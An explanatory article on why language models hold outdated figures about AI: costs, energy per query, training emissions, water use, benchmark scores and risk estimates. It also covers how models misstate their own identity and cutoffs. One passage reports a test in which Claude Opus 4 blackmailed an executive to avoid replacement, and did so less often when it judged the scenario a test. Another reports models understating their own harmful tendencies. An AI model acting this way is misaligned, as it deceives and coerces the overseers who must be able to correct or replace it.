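# Outdated figures about AI in training data, and what language models believe about themselves

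## How language models learn facts about AI

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Some of that writing is about AI, including news stories, price lists, research papers, forum posts and scores on standard tests called benchmarks, so a model can answer questions about AI systems, including itself. But the writing is older than the model, and AI changes quickly, so the costs, abilities and risks a model describes are often those of earlier systems.

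A simple version of the problem appears when people ask a model about itself. Mammouth, a service that offers models from several developers, answers two frequent user questions about this in its help page *Model versions (FAQ)*. When users asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for its version, it identified itself as GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model. Others asked Anthropic's Claude when its knowledge ended, and it answered 2023, although Anthropic gave the date as April 2024 in the opening instructions it used for Claude in its own interface.

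Newer models have since replaced both of these, but the mechanism remains. On a personal website, Ian O'Byrne attributes this kind of mistake to how often names like GPT-3.5 appeared in the training text, which makes a model likely to repeat them. O'Byrne doesn't test this explanation, but it fits with how training works.

### Training and cutoffs

The basic task in training is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A separate program then changes the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this step and gives the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 as about 175 billion weights.

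The quantity that training minimises is next-token cross-entropy, as Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. This loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose, to simplify a great deal, that a collection contains the words "OpenAI's newest model is" a hundred times, and that "GPT-3.5" follows ninety times and "GPT-4o" ten times. The best possible prediction then gives GPT-3.5 a probability of 90%. The newer answer gets no extra credit for being newer. A real model can do better if the surrounding text shows when someone wrote it, because the model can learn that the answer depends on the date, but a bare question from a user seldom carries that information.

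Developers first run this exercise on a very large, mixed collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Many then continue with a smaller, curated collection, in a stage called midtraining. Neither stage is meant to produce an assistant. As The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out, what follows a question in ordinary text usually isn't the answer, so a model fresh from pretraining may well continue a question with something else. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer by showing it examples of instructions with good responses and by turning people's preferences between answers into a reward signal. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. It can therefore teach facts, such as the model's name, as well as behavior.

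Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained and then underwent substantial post-training. The training data included "synthetic data generated by other models". An older model's statements about AI or about itself could in principle reach a newer model this way, although Anthropic also filters its data.

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed while people use the model. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from those weights alone, without documents or search.

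The reported cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. Anthropic publishes this date as the training data cutoff. It also gives a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which it considers the model's knowledge fullest and most dependable. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data cutoff as July 2025 and its reliable knowledge cutoff as January 2025. The last six months of data evidently left patchier knowledge than the rest. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* more broadly describes models as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and weak on rare, recent or niche ones. Researchers can also estimate an effective cutoff by finding which dated version of a source best matches a model's knowledge. This date is often earlier than the reported cutoff.

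For some newer models, the two published dates are the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both and a release date of September 1, 2026, about two months after the model's data ended. Fable 5.2 followed in November with the same June 2026 cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, so it came out more than four months after its data ended.

Other developers have left longer intervals between cutoff and release. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a marketing site's review of developers' documentation, found an interval of about four months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about sixteen for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o, the model in Mammouth's example, has a listed cutoff of October 2023, when GPT-3.5 was already famous, and was released seven months later, in May 2024.

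### What reaches a model through its input

After training, new facts can reach a model only through its input. Part of that input can be a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or service operator places before the conversation. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Simon Willison, 2026) examines the system prompt for Fable 5.1. That prompt gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and the current date, and it instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today.

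Retrieval is the other main way language models get facts about AI. When a user asks a question, the system finds documents, typically with a web search, and places them in the model's input. Lin separates three kinds of memory: parametric memory in the weights, contextual memory in the current input, and external memory in databases and other stores outside the model. Lin uses the distinction to criticise the academic publisher SAGE, whose policy warns that a model trained up to a certain year may have incorrect or incomplete knowledge. Lin thinks the cutoff alone can't show whether this is true of a particular system, and that one also has to ask whether the system relies only on its weights or also uses current retrieval, and how anyone checks the answer.

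A language model won't necessarily believe a page in its input. In *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a user describes asking Google's Gemini which models were at the frontier. The search results named GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, but Gemini's written reasoning treated them as "speculative" and as part of a trend of hypothetical scenarios.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Questions about what a model knows of AI tend to run together three things that can fail separately.

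- **Knowledge of AI systems in general** covers what other models cost, what they can do and what risks they pose.
- **Self-knowledge** is what a model believes about its own identity, abilities, costs and limits. "Believes" is shorthand here for what the model states and acts on, and implies nothing about consciousness.
- **Self-assessment** is a model's estimate of how it will do, or has done, on a particular task.

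A model could have accurate knowledge of what leading systems of 2026 can do and still mistake itself for a system of 2023. The same model might judge correctly that a program it has just written works, because it ran the tests and they passed. Or it might give its own name and benchmark scores perfectly and then be far too confident about the task in front of it. Each kind of knowledge can draw on several sources:

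| Source | AI systems in general | Self-knowledge | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining text | Descriptions, prices and test results from before the cutoff | Claims about earlier or similar models | Common claims about what AI finds easy or hard |
| Post-training examples | Facts that happen to occur in the examples | Name, developer, usual ways of describing its limits | Feedback on how confident an answer should sound |
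| System prompt | Facts about related products | Name, cutoff, current date, available tools | Instructions on when to admit uncertainty |
| Retrieved pages | Current prices and test results | The developer's documentation for the model | Published results on similar tasks |
| Experience within a task | The behaviour of other AI systems it works with | Errors that reveal a missing tool or ability | Failed tests, time used, progress so far |

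The first row matters most for outdated figures, because it lets general claims about AI stand in for facts about the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides some evidence that this substitution is common. Researchers asked models how often they behave in certain ways, then asked the same questions about a capable AI assistant in general, and compared both sets of answers with the models' measured behaviour. The general answers predicted that behaviour just as well as the answers about the self, with a score of +0.28 for how closely they tracked it. If models had special access to facts about themselves, their answers about themselves should have been better predictors.

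Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). Averaging may explain part of the difference, because the higher figure pools several models' answers, which reduces noise. It is more telling that each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. In the study's words, models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model".

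For harmful behaviours, models gave rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower than the rates they gave for a generic agent. Asking models about themselves therefore seems to have added a flattering bias but little information.

The study measured tendencies in behaviour, so its numbers are not a good measure of how well models know their own prices or test scores. Still, if a model's beliefs about itself are largely its beliefs about AI in general, old claims about AI can easily influence them. Self-application is the inference from "AI systems can't do this" to "I can't do this".

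A model may also fail to use information it has when it assesses itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between the information a model contains, the information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and the information that affects its judgments about whether those conclusions are justified. There is evidence that these three can differ in current models. For example, a researcher examining a model's internal states could find signs of an error that the model's assessment of its own answer doesn't reflect. So even if a model's weights contain a correct figure, the model may not use it when judging its own chances of success.

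Experience within a task isn't an unbiased correction either. The same paper discusses evidence that a model becomes more confident in its earlier answer when shown that answer again. It also discusses the opposite tendency, in which models give contrary advice more weight than they should under a Bayesian benchmark, a standard for how far evidence should shift a belief.

### Why a new model is missing from its own training data

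Better data collection can't close one gap in a language model's knowledge of itself, because the model doesn't exist yet when its developer gathers the pretraining text. That text may include rumours about the model or plans for it, and it includes plenty about the model's predecessors, but nobody has yet tested, reviewed or paid for the finished model.

The order of events makes it hard for a language model to learn current figures about itself. The developer collects text, trains the model, post-trains it, measures what it can do, sets a price and releases it. Outsiders begin to publish their own results only after the release. Post-training can teach the model its name and developer, and perhaps some early measurements. It can't easily teach the final test scores, because those describe the model after post-training. The developer could add them in another round of training, but that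 would produce a slightly different model, and the scores would strictly belong to the previous one.

Text from before Fable 5.2's June cutoff could not include the model's own price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that price as $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million tokens of output. The same amounts cost $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1. Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, cost the same as Fable 5.1. It was the most recent model whose price could appear in text from before the cutoff, and its price was 25% higher than Fable 5.2's current one. That text would have been only a few weeks old, so there may not have been much of it.

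Abilities changed more than prices did. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Both models came out after the cutoff. Without search or relevant information in its prompt, Fable 5.2 would have to guess its own score, and the older systems in its training data would be a poor basis for that guess.

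System prompts can supply some of the current information that training data lacks. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that reproduces the prompt in English, shows how much a developer may have to spell out. The prompt gives the model's name, its rank among Anthropic's models, the names of related models and a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2026. It also notes that users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so an earlier message with a different name or cutoff may have been accurate. If a user asks what Claude costs, the prompt instructs the model to say it doesn't know and point to a support page, which keeps it from giving an outdated price.

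System prompts can also give a model facts about related models. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which has a May 2026 cutoff. According to the passage, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, suspended access three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The prompt states that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". System prompts also become outdated unless someone updates them, and this one notes that things may have changed since and tells the model to check for newer information when it can search.

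None of this helps without a system prompt. Claude has one in Anthropic's own app, but Anthropic's tests through the API, the service that lets other companies build Claude into their products, use no added instructions. A company that connects to a model through an API has to supply the model's name and the date itself. Mammouth gives its users this explanation for wrong answers about versions and cutoffs.

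Even in the developer's own app, the published prompt may be only part of what the model receives. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt didn't mention, and the model described detailed rules for using it. It attributed the rules to extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt, on topics such as memory and web search. This is the model's own account, but the detail of the rules makes it plausible. A correct answer in a chat app is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact in training, since the fact may have been in its input.

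## What makes a figure about AI out of date

An outdated price is easy to spot because the developer publishes one number for a named model, and anyone can check whether it has changed. Most other figures about AI are harder to check because they depend on which system someone studied, what it was doing and when.

A figure about AI describes a particular system, workload and date. According to de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, training GPT-3 reportedly took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. That sentence will be just as accurate in ten years because it names the model. "Training an AI model takes 1,287 megawatt-hours" leaves the model out and is badly wrong for later ones. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) puts training runs for models comparable to GPT-4o at 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 44,000 to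 55,000 megawatt-hours. That is some 34 to 42 times as much as GPT-3.

Test scores have more complicated referents. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as an observation and writes out everything that produces it. With the subscripts reduced, the equation is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the score, h is a particular version of a particular test, and θ is the model's ability on the date of the test. The letter p stands for the way the testers prompt the model or connect it to tools, r for the computing budget it gets for its answers, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for noise. Costa doesn't fit this equation to data. Its use is to show how many things can move a score while the model stays the same.

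A stale claim is one that was true, or the best estimate, for a given system at a given time, and that someone repeats as if it still held. Calling a claim stale therefore requires evidence that the value was right, or at least reasonable, for what it first described, and that it is wrong for what people now take it to describe.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. The earlier figure must have been about 8 Wh, which was correct by Google's measure in May 2024 but out of date a year later.

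### Other ways for a figure to mislead

Some figures were wrong when they were published, and newer sources don't change that. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that each prompt to an AI coding agent used about 150 Wh. Fast Company Middle East reported this as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times more. The same article correctly gives the energy as 600 times that of a chatbot query, which comes to 144 Wh at 0.24 Wh per query, so the kilowatt-hour figure is a misprint.

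Other claims are disputed even among people with current information. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes one such dispute, over whether data centres raise electricity prices. US states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, however, an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest to data-centre construction, while some industry observers blamed the grid operator's flawed forecasts. A language model that presents either view as settled misstates the evidence, even if its information is recent.

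Two correct, equally up-to-date figures can also differ because they measure different things. Elsworth and colleagues calculated a second value of 0.10 Wh for the same product in the same month. It covers only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres. The 0.24 Wh figure averages over all Google's data centres and also includes the host computers, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and overheads such as cooling.

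A widely repeated figure can have several of these faults at once. The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, for example, is partly out of date and was probably too high to begin with.

### Where 2.9 watt-hours came from

Alex de Vries, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, published the estimate in a short commentary in the journal *Joule* in October 2023. OpenAI had released no measurements, so de Vries started from a cost model that Patel and Ahmad (2023) had published that February in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*. They assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. They also assumed a model with GPT-3's 175 billion weights, an average of 2,000 tokens per response, and chips that stood idle half the time. On those assumptions, OpenAI needed about 3,617 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips.

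The rest is arithmetic. At its maximum, one of these servers draws 6.5 kilowatts:

3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564 megawatt-hours a day

564 megawatt-hours ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request

Servers rarely draw their maximum power all day, so de Vries wrote that a request used "at most" 2.9 Wh. Patel and Ahmad had also asked readers to challenge their assumptions.

De Vries reached nearly the same number with a second calculation. In February 2023, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said that an exchange with a large language model would probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Google had reported in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, and ten times that is 3 Wh. The agreement between the two results is weaker support than it looks, because the chairman was talking about cost, which includes expensive chips as well as electricity, and the search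 figure was already 14 years old.

The comparison with a Google search also comes from this second calculation. Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* says in the present tense that a question to a language model uses about ten times the electricity of a search, leaving out "at most", the model and the year. The article also gives ChatGPT nearly 200 million users, whereas Ostrovsky puts the number at roughly a billion a week in June 2026. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) repeats the 2.9 Wh figure without making a stale claim, because it lists it as the "old 2023" estimate. Repeating the figure without its date is more common, and this matters for what language models learn.

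### Newer estimates for ordinary queries

Epoch AI, a research group, redid the calculation in February 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o used 100 billion weights at a time and that a typical answer had 500 tokens:

500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations

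An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed it would need a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve only 10% of full speed in practice, which makes it one second. With its share of the server and the data centre, a chip needs up to 1,500 watts, and servers draw about 70% of their maximum on average:

1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

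OpenAI hadn't published the size of GPT-4o or the number of tokens in a typical answer. Epoch AI chose values it thought would overstate the energy use, but noted that other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. That range includes the old figure, so this calculation alone could not rule it out.

Google had much better data because it could measure its own machines. Elsworth and colleagues recorded the power use of the computers that served Gemini, added overheads and divided by the number of prompts. The result was 0.24 Wh per prompt, of which the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, their host computers 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overheads about 0.02 Wh each. The figure leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device.

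A third estimate came from Microsoft. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated large open models, whose speed on standard hardware is public. *Joule*, the journal that had carried de Vries's commentary, published the paper in 2026. Leaving aside a term for future efficiency gains, its formula for the energy of a query is

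E = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × P × L ÷ TPS

Here P is the server's power draw in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and TPS is the number of tokens per second the server produces for all users combined. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours (Wh). If a server draws 7 kilowatts and produces 2,300 tokens per second in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer uses about 0.3 Wh.

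The formula shows why laboratory tests can mislead. A commercial server works on many requests at once, a practice called batching, which greatly raises TPS but raises power much less. A test that sends one request at a time attributes the whole server's power use to a single user. Oviedo and colleagues compare tests of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2025. A set-up without batching used about 1 Wh per query, while more realistic ones used 0.04 or 0.05 Wh.

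In the simulation, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of answer length, server power and data-centre overhead. For ordinary queries to models with more than 200 billion weights, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60.

Three methods agree on roughly 0.3 Wh, but they are less independent than they appear. Google and Microsoft both sell AI services and have an interest in low figures. Oviedo and colleagues also cite agreement with the figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave without explanation in June 2025. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, wonders whether Altman found Epoch AI's number and relied on it. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark is a better check. It measured 0.21 Wh for the largest Llama 3.1 model under realistic conditions, while the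 simulation gave 0.39 Wh for that model. Part of the gap is because most such measurements count only the energy used by the chips.

### How much of the fall was real

The drop from 2.9 to 0.3 Wh reflects both better technology and the correction of a poor assumption. Epoch AI considers the assumed length of answers the most important difference. Patel and Ahmad assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while answers in a large collection of real chatbot conversations averaged around 260 tokens.

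The difference between the two estimates can be roughly divided among its causes. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the answer, cutting the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500 divides the estimate by four. Assuming that servers draw 70% of their maximum power divides it by another 1.4. Together, these corrections would have lowered the 2023 estimate by a factor of about 5.7, to about 0.5 Wh. That would leave less than a factor of two for more efficient chips and a model that uses fewer weights. The split is rough because the calculations also differ in how busy they assume the chips to be and in how they treat the user's input.

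Google's history suggests that real progress played a much larger role. Elsworth and colleagues attribute their 33-fold reduction to better models (a factor of 23) and fuller use of machines (a factor of 1.4), and leave the small remainder unexplained. Ritchie had used a figure of 3 Wh in a May 2025 article and revisited it that August in light of Google's data. Ritchie reasoned that if a Gemini prompt had used 8 or 9 Wh a year earlier, 3 Wh was "a reasonable estimate for last year, but not anymore".

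Generalizing from Gemini to other chatbots in that way is risky because of how Google defines its median. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, find the one that handles the middle prompt, and report that model's average. If Google moved most of its users from a large model to a small one during the year, the median would fall sharply, even if neither model had become more efficient. Users' prompts would still take less energy, but the drop would be little evidence of how much ChatGPT used in 2023.

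The 2.9 Wh figure was probably several times too high for an ordinary ChatGPT exchange even when it was new, though it was a defensible upper limit given how little data existed. Oviedo and colleagues call it an "outdated estimate" and also fault it for assuming conditions unlike those of a commercial service. The second criticism has nothing to do with the figure's age, and a language model that learned the newer figures would benefit from learning both criticisms.

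### When an old figure is too low

People now use language models for more than ordinary chat. Reasoning models write long passages of intermediate work before they answer, and agents call a model many times during a task.

When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer length from 300 to 5,000 tokens, median energy use rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Longer inputs also increase energy use. Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-4o query uses about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 tokens of input, the length of a short paper, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000.

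Estimates for agents are even higher. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a study in which agents used 62 to 136 times more energy per query than a model uses for a single response. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, built on Epoch AI's work to estimate the energy used for each kind of token, then applied those estimates to logs of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By this estimate, the median session used about 41 Wh.

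Hausfather did the same for eight weeks of heavy use in mid-2026. The 1,138 prompts Hausfather typed led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were text the agent had already processed, because the model goes back over the earlier work at each step. Reprocessing text takes less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much and also tried values from 1% to 25%. The total was around 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a plausible range of 60 to 290 Wh.

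Hausfather admits to being an unusually heavy user. Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, and that a 100-word message to one takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The old figure of 2.9 Wh is too high for those users' messages and about 50 times too low for Hausfather's prompts.

| Energy | Source | System and workload | Date |
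|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Wh | de Vries | ChatGPT, assuming 2,000-token answers and maximum power | Early 2023 |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | February 2025 |
| 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | May 2025 |
| 0.31 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues | Large open models, answers of about 300 tokens | 2025 |
| 3.91 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues | Large open models, answers of about 5,000 tokens | 2025 |
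| 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | July 2026 |
| 41 Wh | Couch | Median Claude Code session | January 2026 |
| 150 Wh | Skeptical Science | Average prompt to Claude Code by a heavy user | Mid-2026 |

Multiplying even a current figure for the median query by the number of queries can underestimate total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would need 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, more than twice the median. Part of the difference is an allowance for spare capacity and networking, and the rest is because a few long answers raise the average but not the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

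### Training emissions and water

The claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper estimated that one Google project had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what five American cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. The project was an automated search through many possible model designs, a far larger job than training one model of that time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) later calculated that the search had actually emitted about 3.2 tonnes. The earlier estimate overstated the size of the trial runs and assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google's.

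The "five cars" figure was wrong from the start for training a single model in 2019, and it's much too low for developing a model today. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, add up the emissions from developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The total is about 4,251 tonnes, 15 times the five-car figure, and the leading companies' models are larger. The final training runs account for only 647 tonnes. Most of the rest came from experiments and failed runs, with smaller amounts from generating training data and manufacturing the hardware. Counting only the final runs would understate the computing work about fivefold.

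Energy per chat query and emissions per model have therefore moved in opposite directions, so a language model can't correct its old figures by assuming that AI keeps getting cleaner or keeps getting dirtier.

Even careful researchers can change what a figure refers to when they restate it. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that developing an earlier series of models had about half the impact of training them, which makes development roughly a third of the two combined. The 2026 paper, which has two of the same authors, restates development's share as about half of total compute and uses that as the baseline for a rise to 82%, so the rise may be larger than reported.

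Water figures depend even more on what the researchers count. Elsworth and colleagues cite an older estimate that GPT-3 used a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Their own figure for Google's Gemini is 0.26 millilitres, but it covers only cooling at the data centre. The method behind the older estimate also includes water consumed by power stations, so the newer figure is not a direct replacement.

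For Olmo 3, the whole result depends on this choice. The data centre's cooling system recirculates its water, so Morrison, Smith and Strubell put consumption on site at zero. All the water used in running the machines, nearly 15.9 million litres, went into generating their electricity. If Google's electricity required as much water as Olmo 3's, 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, a Gemini prompt would need another 0.3 millilitres, roughly doubling the published figure of 0.26. The total would still be far below 10 millilitres, so better efficiency and different assumptions must explain most of the gap. But age can't fully explain it, since the French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer in July 2025, a month before Google published its figure.

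### Test scores

Scores can become outdated faster than energy figures. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as high, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

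The 2.5% was a good measurement and is still correct for the best agent of October 2025. The general claim that "AI agents can complete about 2.5% of freelance projects" was a fair summary for a short while and is now out of date. The newer figure of 41.3% also needs to be tied to a specific model and setting, since Anthropic's announcement reports it for one model at high effort, which corresponds to the computing budget r in Costa's equation. Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index covers only a selection of freelance projects.

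The systems improved on this test, but a score can also become outdated because the test itself changed. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. After METR revised its tasks, Costa compared the old and new results for the seven models that had both. The comparison used a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 would mean that the versions differ only by a constant factor. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, but they are enough to show that comparing an old score with a new one can exaggerate or hide progress unless someone first works out how the two versions relate.

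### Risk estimates and opinions

Figures about the risks of AI come from at least three sources that people often mix up: tests of how models behave, individuals' probability estimates, and surveys of experts.

Measured rates of unsafe behaviour go out of date in the same way as other test scores. In June 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, described a test in which each model was placed in a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of the runs. That rate applies to one model in a scenario built to leave it few other options. It doesn't show how often later models would attempt blackmail, or how often any model would in ordinary use. Even for Opus 4, the rate depended heavily on the set-up. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, the model attempted blackmail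 in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test.

A personal probability goes out of date when the person revises it. In a BBC interview in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He had previously said 10%. Such estimates don't come from experiments, and well-informed people give very different ones.

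Surveys collect many such opinions. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. A median like this summarizes a group's opinions and doesn't measure the danger, however many researchers are surveyed.

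An estimate of AI risk also refers to a specific outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects around 10% of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Extinction is only one kind of existential outcome. A probability of catastrophe and a probability of extinction can therefore differ widely, even if the same person gives both on the same day.

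An opinion goes out of date when the person who holds it changes their mind, although a dated record of what they said stays true. For example, "Hinton thinks the risk is 10%" was already out of date by December 2024, when Hinton said 10% to 20%. Survey results go out of date in a similar way, as researchers change their minds and new people enter the field.

An opinion can also become outdated when the evidence behind it changes, even if its holder has said nothing new. Someone who gave a low probability in 2023 because AI agents could hardly complete a simple project would have reason to reconsider in 2026, but the new evidence doesn't determine the new number. They might think more capable agents are more dangerous, or be reassured by what researchers have learned from studying them. A language model would be wrong to adjust an old opinion by itself and present the result as the person's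 current view.

Finally, an estimate with a fixed end date changes simply because time passes. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2034 and thought it equally likely to strike in any year it hadn't already happened. After two years without one, eight remain, and the probability for those years is

1 − 0.9^(8/10) ≈ 8.1%

The person has not changed their mind about anything, yet "10% by 2034" is no longer their estimate.

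Some opinions change much faster than others. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that year moved up to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys.

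## Why training data favours older figures

When someone publishes a better estimate, pages with the old one usually stay online, so a developer gathering text for a new model collects both. By then, people have had longer to copy the old figure than the new one. Web crawls also keep collecting old pages, and the usual cleaning misses many of the duplicates. Few people have yet written about the most recent months when the text is gathered.

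### Copies build up

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 either said a query uses 3 watt-hours (Wh) or compared it to ten Google searches. The 3 Wh figure is de Vries's 2023 estimate rounded up. Another 22 articles gave other precise numbers, probably derived from that figure. Only 5 called for caution. Nine repeated the claim, by then almost six years old, that training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars.

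Many of these journalists had nothing newer to use. Epoch AI had published its estimate of 0.3 Wh only two months earlier, and developers were disclosing less than before. Luccioni and colleagues also examined developers' disclosures about the environmental impact of 754 notable models. The share of models with directly reported energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10%. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders to estimate either.

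An old figure can appear in more of the training data than its replacement, even if every writer switches to the new one at once. De Vries's estimate came out in October 2023 and Epoch AI's 16 months later, in February 2025. Suppose a developer collects text up to October 2025, and writers publish the same number of articles on the subject every month, always with the newest figure. Sixteen months of articles then contain the old figure and eight contain the new one, so two thirds of the articles are out of date. If half the writers keep using the old figure after February 2025, the share rises to five sixths.

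### Old pages in new crawls

Much of the text in training collections comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published large copies of the web since 2008. A new crawl mostly revisits known addresses. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) puts the May 2019 crawl at 2.65 billion pages, of which 825 million had addresses that no earlier crawl contained. The other 69% or so were repeats. This is only a rough guide to the age of the text, since a newspaper's front page changes daily at the same address, and an old article can move to a new address.

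Common Crawl's way of choosing pages may also favour older ones. According to *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a separate collection of web pages, Common Crawl gives priority to addresses that score well on two measures of how other pages link to them. An older article has had more time to gather links, which probably gives it an advantage over a new one, although *ClueWeb22* doesn't test this.

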